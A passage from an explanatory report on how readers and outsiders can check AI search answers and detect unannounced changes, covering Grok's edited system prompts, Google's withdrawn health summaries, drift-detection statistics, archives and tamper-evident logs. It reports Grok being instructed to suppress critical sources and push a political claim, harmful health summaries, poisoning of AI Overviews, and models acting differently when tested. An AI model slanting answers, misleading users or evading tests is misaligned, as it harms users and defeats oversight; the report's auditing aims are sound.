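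Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, measured trust, reliance and accuracy together. They asked people to check details that a language model had extracted from news articles about threatened animals, and made about 30% of the details wrong on purpose. One article covered a project in Scotland that fed predators to keep them away from the nests of a rare grouse, and a wrong answer placed the study in Alberta, Canada. Each participant checked the answers with one of three aids:

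- The full article.
- The three paragraphs that best matched the answer, which ordinary search software had picked out.
- An explanation of the answer by a language model.

Both the paragraphs and the explanations made checking faster. People given the paragraphs judged answers about as accurately as people given the full article, but people given the explanations accepted more answers and were less likely to catch the wrong ones. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full article may still be best for complicated answers, because a few paragraphs can leave out something important.

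The result for explanations may partly reflect how the researchers asked for them. They prompted the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. A model told to look for mistakes might have been more useful. Still, a search engine that explains its own answers has a similar problem if it treats them as right from the start.

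On this evidence, a search company that wants to help readers judge its answers should put the relevant passage next to each claim, rather than rely on a bare link or a second piece of machine-written text. Irons and colleagues' participants had to check every answer, so nobody knows how many people would read the passages during an ordinary search. But readers wouldn't have to click to see a passage on the results page, and they would see some of the publisher's own words, as they do in featured snippets.

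## Unannounced changes: Grok's instructions and Google's health summaries

Quoting the source beside each claim helps readers check the current answer, but it doesn't show them whether that answer has changed. In 2025, the instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok changed at least twice without notice to users. In January 2026, Google stopped showing AI Overviews for some questions about liver tests without announcing it. In both cases, outsiders revealed the changes.

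### Five causes of a changed answer

Some changes happen by chance, because a language model generates its words partly at random and a search engine may retrieve different pages each time. When Guardian reporters repeated health searches for an investigation published in January 2026, they got different summaries drawn from different sources, according to Search Engine Journal.

New web pages can also change an answer, and some people publish pages for this purpose. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reported the FBI's allegation that an Oregon man had "poisoned" AI Overviews to support his claim to be an NFL player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

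A company may switch to a new model, as Google did when it moved AI Overviews to Gemini 3 in January 2026. In October, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Grok Bot would start using other companies' models. Musk's stated rule was "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome", so the model could presumably change again whenever a better one came out.

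Staff can also edit the standing instructions that a model receives with every question, or withdraw or alter the answer to a particular query.

| Cause | What a user might see |
|---|---|
| Random variation | A different answer when they repeat the search straight away |
| New web pages | Unfamiliar links, perhaps to pages with recent dates |
| A new model | An announcement, if the company makes one, and perhaps a change of style |
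| Edited instructions | Nothing, unless the company publishes the instructions or the edit has odd effects |
| A withdrawn or altered answer | A missing or different answer, with no explanation |

Users would notice most of these changes only if they remembered or had saved the old answer. Even then, a missing AI Overview doesn't prove that Google removed it, because most searches don't produce one anyway. Repeated searches and archived pages can help show why it is missing, but few people would do this for a question about liver tests. Edits and withdrawals, which let staff target a particular subject, leave the least evidence.

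### An instruction to ignore critics

Grok answers questions in its own app and replies to posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. Like other chatbots, it has a system prompt, which is text instructions that its developer places ahead of each conversation. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

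Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the change. According to Fortune (2025), he said an employee had made it without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". The Decoder (2025) reported on 23 February that Babuschkin had called the edit "obviously not in line with our values" and said xAI had reversed it once users complained.

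Grok could still cite sources while the instruction was in force. Someone asking who spreads misinformation on X might have received an answer with working links that supported every sentence. Checking those links would not have revealed the instruction, because links show which pages an answer used, and the instruction affected which pages Grok left out.

Users found the edit because they could read the instructions. Babuschkin said at the time that xAI left its system prompts unprotected so that people could see what it was asking Grok to do. That openness made xAI look worse than secrecy would have, but it also got the problem fixed quickly.

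### White genocide in a baseball answer

The next edit was much easier to spot, because for several hours on 14 May 2025 Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about an organised campaign to kill white people in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked about the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson and received a reply about white genocide. According to IT-Online, Grok cited no research or sources for these comments.

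Two days later, xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The edit told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which the company said violated its policies and values. It didn't name the person responsible. It promised three measures:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website that programmers use to share files and track changes to them.
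- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review.
- It would set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

xAI already had a review process, but whoever made the edit got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

Grok also cast doubt on the accepted figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder reported that xAI had not said whether the same edit was responsible, though the company later said it was. Even when a company admits to a change, users may not know which strange answers it caused.

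Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that people had long suspected Musk or his lieutenants of interfering with Grok for political reasons, but that Grok often contradicted Musk, including on immigration and transgender issues. The clumsiness of the May edit fits xAI's account of someone acting alone, but only xAI investigated, so outsiders can't rule out that Musk or his lieutenants were behind it. Either way, one person or a small group could change what Grok told its users about a political question.

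People noticed the edit within hours because Grok mentioned South Africa in conversations about baseball. If the edit had affected only questions about South Africa, most readers would probably have seen nothing wrong, because a slanted answer would still have been on topic. The February edit was closer to that kind of change, and users caught it by reading Grok's instructions rather than its answers.

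### Whether xAI kept publishing

xAI had promised that the public could review "every prompt change that we make to Grok". It broke this promise within two months. On 8 July 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, described new instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. That week Grok also posted antisemitic replies. xAI blamed these on a prompt that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

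The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line did not appear in the published history. xAI was updating the GitHub files by hand, and Willison suggested making them update automatically whenever the live instructions changed. Some of xAI's later fixes did appear in the published history. Willison reported on 15 July that one of them told Grok not to trust other people's descriptions of its identity.

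In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, still credited xAI with releasing its prompts regularly (*Indicator System Prompt Transparency*, 2025). It listed separate files for Grok's website and for Grok's replies on X. But SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the GitHub files, listed the last change as six months earlier in a copy archived on 31 May 2026. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products.

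xAI may simply have had nothing to publish for six months, but this seems unlikely given how often it changed the instructions in 2025. The more probable explanation is that it stopped keeping the public copy up to date.

Even a current copy would be hard to verify. The files are templates that software fills in before the model receives them, and users have to trust xAI that Grok runs on the published version. The missing line from July became public only because xAI quoted it when explaining what had gone wrong. Users also have little else to compare Grok's behaviour with. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no detailed public specification of how xAI's or Google's models should behave, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both publish one.

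Anthropic logs changes to its chat prompts, though the institute noted that Willison had found that the published text omitted the descriptions of the model's tools. In November 2025, OpenAI, Google and Meta published no system prompts for their leading models. Google's Gemini models write AI Overviews for billions of people. If a Google employee instructed those models to ignore critics of the company, users could not find the edit in a published prompt.

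### Two questions about liver tests

For an investigation, the Guardian showed Google's AI Overviews on health to charities and medical experts, and several objected strongly. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK said advice to avoid high-fat foods was "completely incorrect" and could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Athena Lamnisos of the Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, criticised a summary that listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. Stephen Buckley of the mental health charity Mind said some answers about psychosis and eating disorders could lead people to avoid seeking help.

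Google disputed the findings. It said that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", that the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice, and that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets.

On 11 January the Guardian reported that AI Overviews had disappeared for two queries asking for the normal ranges for "liver blood tests" and "liver function tests". The summaries had given many numbers without allowing for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Two days later, both searches returned short excerpts from ordinary results, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026).

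At first, users could bring a summary back by rewording the question. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reported that the liver function test (LFT) searches "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" still produced one, and that Google was reviewing these examples. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) found that Google had removed summaries only for specific phrases, not for health searches in general.

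The results for the reworded queries may have changed soon afterwards. Storyboard18 cites checks made several hours after the Guardian's report, in which none of the variations tried produced an AI Overview, although Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode. Google could have extended the withdrawal, or the checks could have caught ordinary variation in when summaries appear. It isn't clear from Google's public statements which of these happened.

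Google told The Independent, "We do not comment on individual removals within Search." It said it makes "broad improvements" when AI Overviews miss context and acts under its policies where appropriate. It also said its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many cases the information "was not inaccurate" and had support from high-quality websites.

This defence could be correct without answering the main complaint. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust said that a liver function test is a collection of different blood tests, and that the summaries' bold lists made it easy to miss that the numbers might not apply to a reader's own test. The summaries also didn't warn that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. Checking each claim against its source wouldn't catch this problem, because a summary can copy every number correctly from a good medical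 page and still falsely reassure someone who needs treatment.

Someone who had read the summary in December and repeated the search in mid-January would have seen ordinary results and no sign that anything had been wrong. However, in several of the searches that Storyboard18 describes, the top result was the Guardian's article about the problem. The article was close to a correction notice, but a newspaper had written it, and readers saw it there only because Google's ranking systems happened to place it first.

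### Quiet fixes and correction notices

Newspapers often print a correction when they find a serious error. Google could do the same above its search results, but there are reasons to fix answers quietly. Removing a dangerous summary takes less time than agreeing on the wording of a correction, and patients benefit from the speed. A correction might also spread the error. Someone who had never seen the false claim that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid fat could read it in the correction and remember only the claim.

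A notice may also fail to reach the people who saw a mistake. Newspaper readers tend to come back to the same newspaper, but someone who looked up a liver test once may never repeat the search. Google's summaries vary so much that different people may have seen different mistakes.

Google could accept all of these arguments and still tell users about the removal. It could remove the summary first and explain the removal later. The notice could give the right advice without repeating the wrong advice, and Google could contact signed-in users whose search history showed they had looked up the question. Such messages might alarm some people unnecessarily, so it would make sense to send them only for errors that could cause serious harm.

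Public notices also help people who never saw the error. Goldman thought track records may be a layperson's best evidence about whom to trust, and a company that removes its mistakes without comment prevents readers from tracking them. BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025) argued that regulators should hold AI search results about health to standards of transparency, accuracy and accountability. It also recommended that public institutions work with technology companies to flag misleading health content clearly.

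A visible amendment can be simple. 404 Media put a dated update with xAI's explanation at the top of its Grok story. The Decoder added Babuschkin's confirmation above its earlier report and kept the original, more tentative wording, so returning readers could see what had changed.

A public record of its summaries would sometimes help Google too. Soon after AI Overviews launched in May 2024, people shared fake screenshots along with real ones, according to *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral*, an Associated Press story republished by Value the Markets. Google could use the record to prove which screenshots were fake, and its critics could use it to prove which were complete.

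Google does sometimes admit mistakes publicly. In the same story, its head of search, Liz Reid, acknowledged that "some odd, inaccurate or unhelpful" summaries had appeared, and Google said it had made more than a dozen technical improvements. It also confirmed the fault that removed links in February 2026. In May 2026, AI Overviews treated the search "ignore" as a command when users wanted a definition. MediaPost's *The Word That Broke Google AI Overviews, Literally* (2026) reported that Google's head of search had confirmed the cause.

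These were mostly absurd answers or software faults, which are easy to admit because nobody would defend them. The liver summaries were harder to correct because Google maintained that much of the information was accurate, and a traditional correction would have required it to concede a point it disputed.

The law may make such concessions riskier. In June 2026, a Munich court ruled that AI Overviews are Google's own words and that the company is liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, 2026). Google is contesting the decision (MediaPost, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026). The ruling strengthens the comparison with newspapers, which are also responsible for what they publish. It gives Google a stronger reason to remove false claims quickly, but the company's lawyers may advise against publicly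 admitting that a claim was false.

A withdrawal notice could avoid much of this difficulty. Google could say when it removed the summary and add that normal liver results don't rule out serious disease. This would warn readers without requiring Google to repeat the numbers or agree that they were wrong. Google couldn't publish a notice for every change, because the wording of its summaries changes almost every time. But the answers that staff withdraw after a complaint are probably few enough to list.

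## Detecting a changed answer: repeated queries, archives and logs

AI answers to the same query vary even when nobody has changed the system, so one different answer is weak evidence of a change. Outsiders who suspect an unannounced change need to repeat the query enough times to rule out chance and compare the results with a trustworthy record of earlier answers.

### Separating a change from chance

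Suppose Google's summary about liver tests tells people to see a doctor in 80% of answers to the same query. Two screenshots, one taken before a suspected change and one after, would differ on this advice 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32) even if the system hadn't changed.

Now suppose someone runs the query 50 times in one week and finds the advice in 40 answers, then runs it 50 times the next week and finds it in 25. A standard test divides the drop by the typical size of a chance difference:

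z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ s(1 − s) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two weeks' shares (0.8 and 0.5), n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of queries (50 each), and s is the share for both weeks together (65 out of 100). The drop is 0.3 and the denominator is about 0.095, so z is about 3.1. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would occur about 0.2% of the time (p = 0.002).

That looks convincing for a single claim, but anyone who monitors a search engine will probably watch many. With 200 claims and the usual threshold of 0.05, about ten would raise a false alarm in a week when nothing had changed. A simple correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of claims, which gives 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. The drop from 40 to 25 misses this threshold, but the same shares pass it with twice as many queries:

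| Queries per week | Answers with the claim | z | p | Below 0.00025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40, then 25 | 3.1 | 0.002 | No |
| 100 | 80, then 50 | 4.4 | 0.00001 | Yes |

This correction covers only one pair of weeks. A year of weekly checks would involve about 10,000 comparisons, which would lower the threshold to about 0.000005, and the larger sample's p-value is slightly above that. It would take fewer queries to treat the first alarm as provisional and run a new batch about that claim alone. The comparison should include several earlier weeks, because the week with 40 appearances may have been unusually high.

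Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If the advice fell from 80% of answers to 70%, 50 queries a week would detect the drop only about a fifth of the time, even at the 0.05 threshold. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 290 queries a week. A newspaper that reports "no change" should also report how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, makes this a requirement for measuring whether a model's behaviour has shifted.

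### Keeping everything else the same

The formula shows whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance, but the difference could come from the way somebody collected them. A fair comparison needs at least these controls:

| What could differ | How to control it |
|---|---|
| Location | Send every query from the same place, with the same language settings |
| Account | Sign out and open a fresh browser for each query, so that earlier searches have no effect |
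| Wording | Use exactly the same words, or the same set of paraphrases, in both weeks |
| Date | Spread the queries over the same days and hours each week, and save the cited pages |
| Product | Record whether the answer came from an AI Overview, AI Mode or a chat assistant, and with what settings |

Someone who tests a search product in only one mode could miss a change that affects people who use another. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it deliberately harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

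The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If a search engine stores an answer and serves it again for the next 50 queries, those 50 results contain only one answer. Paraphrased questions cause a milder version of this problem, because a model tends to answer them alike. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of most questions but treated each set of six as a single unit when calculating uncertainty.

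A good way to catch such mistakes is to compare two batches from the same period, which Kaplan calls a null test. If far more than 5% of the claims seem to have changed between Monday's queries and Tuesday's, the method is probably flagging ordinary variation as change.

Someone must also check whether each answer contains the claim, probably using another language model if there are thousands of answers. Kaplan argues that this judge needn't be perfect, because its mistakes largely cancel out if it makes the same ones before and after. But the judge could also change without notice, so it is safest to save the answers from both weeks and label them together with one fixed version of the judge.

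### How much AI search varies by itself

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) measured this variation in Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Google's Gemini. Sielinski ran 200 queries on each of three subjects (bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear) and repeated them daily for nine days. Sielinski works for IQRush, a company that studies how often AI answers cite particular websites.

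Sielinski compared two answers to the same query by dividing the number of websites cited in both by the number cited in either. Two answers that cited ten websites each, with five in common, would score 5/15, or 0.33. The typical score was about 0.3 for Gemini, between 0.33 and 0.40 for SearchGPT, and 0.5 for Perplexity. Gemini almost never cited exactly the same set of websites twice.

Changes to web pages were not the main reason the citations varied. Sielinski saved the text of each cited page and calculated a checksum, a short code that changes if the text does. Most pages stayed the same from one day to the next. Sielinski also repeated the running-gear queries every ten minutes for about four hours, which left little time for pages to change. Even then, Tom's Guide's share of SearchGPT's citations ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%. The ten-minute results for Gemini are less reliable because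 Sielinski reports them but also lists Gemini as excluded from that part of the study.

The test described above can mistake normal variation over time for a real change. On the first day, National Geographic received 3.2% of Gemini's citations about bird feeders (95% confidence interval 2.4% to 4.2%), but it received almost none on the next eight days and averaged 0.5% over all nine. The interval accounted for chance differences between answers on the same day, but not for differences between days. Similarly, a fall from 40 appearances to 25 may be unremarkable if the share often varies that much from week to week. Collecting several weeks of answers before running the test would show how much the share normally varies.

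Someone who compares each week's results only with the previous week's could also miss a gradual change. Sielinski ranked websites about bird feeders by how often Gemini cited them. Rankings on consecutive days had an average correlation of 0.87, but the correlation between the first day and the ninth was only 0.69. Comparing later results with an early baseline as well can help catch such changes.

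Sielinski estimates that measuring a website's share of citations with a confidence interval no wider than five percentage points takes 40 to 50 queries on Gemini, about 100 on Perplexity and at least 150 on SearchGPT. People should choose the number of queries in advance, because SearchGPT's intervals sometimes narrowed and then widened again as more answers came in. Stopping while the interval was narrow would make the result look more certain than it was.

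These figures measure how much the cited websites vary, not how much the claims do. The claims may vary less, because two answers can cite different running magazines and recommend the same shoe. Answers about news and politics might vary more than answers about bird feeders.

### Comparing whole answers

Counting appearances works only for claims that somebody thought to watch. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that compares complete outputs, so it can detect a change that nobody anticipated. It works roughly like this:

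1. Collect several earlier answers and several later answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. Measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character or piece of a word.
3. Find the average similarity between earlier answers, between later answers, and between earlier and later ones.
4. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.
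5. Shuffle the answers between the two batches many times, repeat the calculation, and see how often chance gives a result as large.

Suppose two earlier answers match at 30 of 50 positions on average, and so do two later ones, but an earlier and a later answer match at only 22. The result is 30 + 30 − 2 × 22 = 16. If nothing had changed, an earlier and a later answer would also match at about 30 positions, and the result would be close to zero. Statisticians call this measure the maximum mean discrepancy.

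In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several types of alteration, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. These included compressing a model to make it cheaper to run and adding a hidden watermark to its text. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per check. Eleven produced different outputs from the versions Meta had released.

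The test could also detect when the researchers had retrained a model on computer code, even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. An update aimed at one subject may therefore detectably change answers about others. An edited instruction about one public figure or a summary withdrawn by staff is less likely to have this effect, because neither changes the underlying model.

Applying the test to a search engine would be harder. Outsiders have no reference copy of Google's model, so they would have to use saved answers from an earlier date, which Gao and colleagues suggest for services that change over time. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative that checks the probability that a reference model assigns to the words a service produces. Outsiders would need to run the reference model themselves, which they can do with Llama but not with Gemini.

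Search answers also change when the web does, so the test would count an updated football score as a difference. It would work better on questions with stable sources, or on an assistant with web search turned off. The test also doesn't measure how important a change is. A new greeting at the start of every answer would shift all the later characters and look like a large change, while a different drug dose might alter only one digit.

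### The 2023 argument about ChatGPT

The choice of questions can mislead, as an early dispute about ChatGPT shows. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT. The paper's first version seemed to confirm what many users already suspected, that GPT-4 had become worse. GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March but only 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

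In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "yes". When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They concluded that all the versions were equally bad at the task and that only their usual answer had changed.

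Chen and colleagues then published a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, little better than guessing. The two sides probably disagreed because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5. The March version could apparently spot the easy ones, and the June version called almost everything composite.

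GPT-4 had also stopped writing out its reasoning. The prompt asked it to think step by step, but its average reply fell from 638 characters to about four. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model can keep an ability but stop displaying it in response to a particular prompt. Such a change is still a problem for people whose prompts have stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence that OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4 worse, and said Zaharia had confirmed that the study didn't claim this.

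The differences are unlikely to be due to chance. On another task, counting "happy numbers", 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers changed between March and June. By comparison, Kaplan notes that Chen and colleagues found the same version giving a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of repeats.

Someone testing a search engine could easily make a similar mistake. If they ask whether foods are safe in pregnancy but choose only safe ones, they could mistake a more cautious model for a less accurate one. The questions need to include some whose right answer is "no".

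OpenAI had labelled the March and June versions, so Chen and colleagues knew they were comparing two different models. Willison (2023) still thought the main problem was the lack of explanation, and asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed in undocumented ways. Kaplan summarises a more recent case in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

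### What the tests cannot explain

A convincing result shows that the answers changed but not why, though other evidence can narrow down the cause. If the cited pages dropped the claim at the same time, the change to those pages is the most likely explanation. If hundreds of unrelated claims shifted on the same day, the company may have switched to a new model.

If one claim disappears from an answer while its source pages and all the other answers stay the same, someone at the company may have edited the model's instructions or altered the answer. A ranking update that demoted a single source could produce the same pattern, and repeated queries can't reliably show which happened.

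Intent is even harder to establish, because staff might remove the same sentence to protect patients, to please an advertiser or by mistake. Everything the public knows about why somebody edited Grok's instructions comes from xAI. An outside test can give reporters good reason to question a company, but it can't show that anyone meant to mislead.

The tests also don't show which version was right, and they can't recover answers from before the monitoring began. A company might recognise the test queries and treat them differently. Kaplan acknowledges that a model that behaves differently on test-like questions could defeat any test based on behaviour alone.

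### Archives of AI answers

All these comparisons depend on old answers, which few people save. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library whose Wayback Machine stores old web pages, has begun saving them. Gold reported for CNN in November 2025, in *Inside the old church where one trillion webpages are being saved*, that the Archive now captures answers from ChatGPT and the summaries at the top of Google's results. Its staff were experimenting with hundreds of news-based prompts a day and saving both the questions and the answers.

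An independent copy is harder to dismiss than a user's screenshot, which anyone could fake. But an archive that runs a few hundred news prompts a day will miss most of what people ask, and might never include a question about liver tests. A single saved answer also can't show how often a claim appeared. To measure that, the archive would have to ask each question many times, so it could cover fewer questions.

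The pages that answers cite are also becoming harder to archive. Lozo (2026) reported in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's* that publishers were blocking the Wayback Machine to keep AI companies from training on their articles. A Nieman Lab analysis quoted by Techdirt found that more than 340 local US news sites were limiting the archive's access by May 2026. The Guardian, which exposed the problems with Google's liver summaries, had also started blocking it. If a cited article later changes and no archive has the old version, nobody can check whether the answer originally matched its source.

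Saving more conversations would also put users' privacy at risk. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* describes how a researcher found shared chatbot conversations on the Internet Archive. Some users may not have realised that a shared link could become public. An archive built only from its operators' own questions avoids exposing anyone, but it misses what real users saw.

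### A log that reveals deletions

Search companies are best placed to record their own answers, but outsiders would need some assurance that a company hadn't edited its records. Certificate Transparency, a system used in web security, offers a partial solution. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a digital certificate to verify the site's identity, but the companies that issue certificates sometimes issue them wrongly. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs that anyone can inspect and that accept new entries but no deletions.

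Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, set out the current design and note that it could log any kind of data. A version for search answers might work as follows:

1. For each answer, the company creates a record with the query, the full text, the links, the time, the country and the version of the model.
2. Software converts the record into a hash, a short code of fixed length. Changing even a comma produces a completely different hash.
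3. The software joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then pairs up the results, and continues until only one hash is left. This is called the root.
4. The company signs and publishes the root, and gives the user a receipt for the answer.

The root depends on every record, but proving that one answer is in the log takes very little data. Suppose a user wants to check the third of eight answers. The user calculates its hash, and the log supplies three others: the hash of answer 4, the combined hash of answers 1 and 2, and the combined hash of answers 5 to 8. Combining all four in the right order should produce the published root.

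Three hashes are enough for eight answers because 2³ is 8. About 20 hashes can prove that one answer is among a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, a common size, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. Doubling the number of answers adds one hash, so a billion answers would need about 30.

If the company later deleted or rewrote the third answer, the root would no longer match the old one. Anyone who had kept the old signed root could ask for a consistency proof, another short list of hashes, which shows that the new log still contains all the old entries unchanged. A company that had deleted or rewritten an entry couldn't produce the proof, and its signature on the old root would be evidence against it. But this works only if somebody outside the company keeps the old roots.

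Such a log would have kept the old entries when Google stopped showing its liver summaries, but it would have received no new ones for those queries. To make withdrawals visible, Google would have to log them too, preferably with a reason.

The log also can't show whether an answer is true, since false answers can be hashed too. Laurie and colleagues' system lets people notice bad certificates, but they don't claim that it prevents them. A bank, for example, can search the log for certificates in its name that it never requested. A log that contains only hashes of answers would be much less useful for this, because nobody could read through it for mistakes. It would mainly help confirm saved copies, such as the Guardian's disputed screenshots of health summaries.

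A log also doesn't ensure that everyone gets the same answer. A company could give journalists a careful answer and everyone else a careless one, log both, and provide each reader with a valid proof. It could also show different people different versions of the log itself. Certificate Transparency, by Laurie and colleagues, acknowledges this weakness in its own design. Users can detect conflicting logs by comparing the roots they receive, but to detect unequal treatment they would have to compare the answers.

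### Keeping searches out of public view

Unlike certificates, searches about pregnancy, debt or a lump in the breast are not meant to be public, and hashing alone wouldn't fully protect them. Someone who suspected that a neighbour had searched for a particular illness could guess the contents of the record, hash the guess and look for a match. Varied wording would make this harder, but short or stored answers could still be easy to guess.

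The usual defence is to add a long random number to each record before hashing it and to give that number only to the user. Outsiders then can't test their guesses, while the user can still reveal the record and prove it is genuine. If the user and the company later delete the record and the random number, the hash left in the log is practically meaningless.

A more private design leaves out the public log. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, built a prototype that keeps a separate tree of hashes for each person's conversations with a chatbot. Both the user and the company sign the root, and the user's devices compare roots to check that the company hasn't shown them different histories. The security data added only 0.9% to the size of a conversation record with 21 KB of text. The prototype is meant to help courts and auditors determine whether a conversation is authentic, and it doesn't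 check whether the answers are correct. It also relies on user accounts, so it wouldn't cover people who search without signing in. Because each history is private, it can't show whether two people received the same treatment.

Nobody seems to have built such a log for search answers or published a detailed proposal for one, though an obscure one may exist. The closest designs serve other purposes, such as *Right to History* (2026), which applies a similar log to the actions of AI agents. It cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof, so proof size is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

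*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) combines a log with secure hardware. The processor signs a statement of which model, prompt and scoring rules it has loaded, and the log stores the statement with a hash of the result. An applicant could then check that the agency had used the approved version. In principle, the same approach could let users check that Grok runs on its published instructions. However, Google answers far more queries than a grant agency evaluates documents, and the design would have to cover Google's retrieval and ranking systems as well as its model.

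A search company could start by logging only its model versions, standing instructions and manual withdrawals, instead of a hash of every answer. These change far less often than answers and contain no private searches. They are also closer to what outsiders most want to know, because a changed hash mostly reflects different wording.

### What a user, a newsroom and a regulator could do

A single user can save an important answer with its exact query, date and links, and ask the Wayback Machine to save the cited pages. Repeating the search five times is also easy, but the results may be hard to interpret. A claim that normally appears in 80% of answers has about a 1 in 3,000 chance (0.2⁵) of being absent from all five, but for a claim that normally appears in 30%, the chance is about 1 in 6 (0.7⁵). A user who has seen the claim only once doesn't know which rate applies. For a medical decision,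 opening the source or calling a doctor is a better use of time than investigating the search engine.

A newsroom has the resources to measure the rate. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a project that put 150 questions a day to six chatbots for two weeks in February 2026, producing about 12,600 answers. The researchers wrote new questions each day to test accuracy on current events, whereas a newsroom looking for unannounced changes would need to repeat the same ones. It could choose 20 health questions, track ten claims in the answers to each, and ask every question 100 times a week. That would cover the 200 claims in the example above with 2,000 searches a week, or just under 290 a day.

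Publishing the list of claims in advance would show that the newsroom hadn't picked out the one dramatic change afterwards, but it would also tell the company which answers to be careful with. The newsroom can avoid this by depositing a hash of the list with another organisation, then revealing the list later and using the hash to prove that it hadn't altered it. Several newsrooms could share the work and search from different places, which would also help show whether answers vary by location. If they find a change, they still have to ask the company what caused it.

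Only a regulator could compel a reply. It could require search companies to keep dated records of new models, edited instructions and withdrawn answers, and to deposit hashes of those records with an independent body so that nobody could rewrite them undetected after a complaint. Inspectors could then compare a change that outsiders had detected with what the company did that week. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, on automatic record-keeping, is a partial precedent, and *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) cites it in its design for tamper-evident records of AI decisions. But the article applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which generally don't include ordinary search summaries.

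Records kept by the company wouldn't be enough, because the company might leave something out. The regulator could also send its own queries from ordinary-looking accounts in different places and compare the answers to check whether users are treated equally, which can't be checked from a log. It wouldn't need anyone's search history for this, and it could keep its queries secret until the test was over.

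## Wikipedia: required sources and a public record of changes

Wikipedia already has much of what critics want from search engines. Its editors must base articles on published sources, and its software keeps a public copy of almost every version of every article.

### The verifiability policy

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as it stood in early 2024, everything in an article must be checkable in a reliable source that somebody has already published. Editors must also add an inline citation, a numbered note beside the text, for:

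- quotations
- claims that somebody has challenged
- claims that somebody is likely to challenge
- contentious claims about people who are alive or died recently

For everything else, a source has to exist, but the editor doesn't have to cite it. An editor can write that Paris is the capital of France without adding a footnote.

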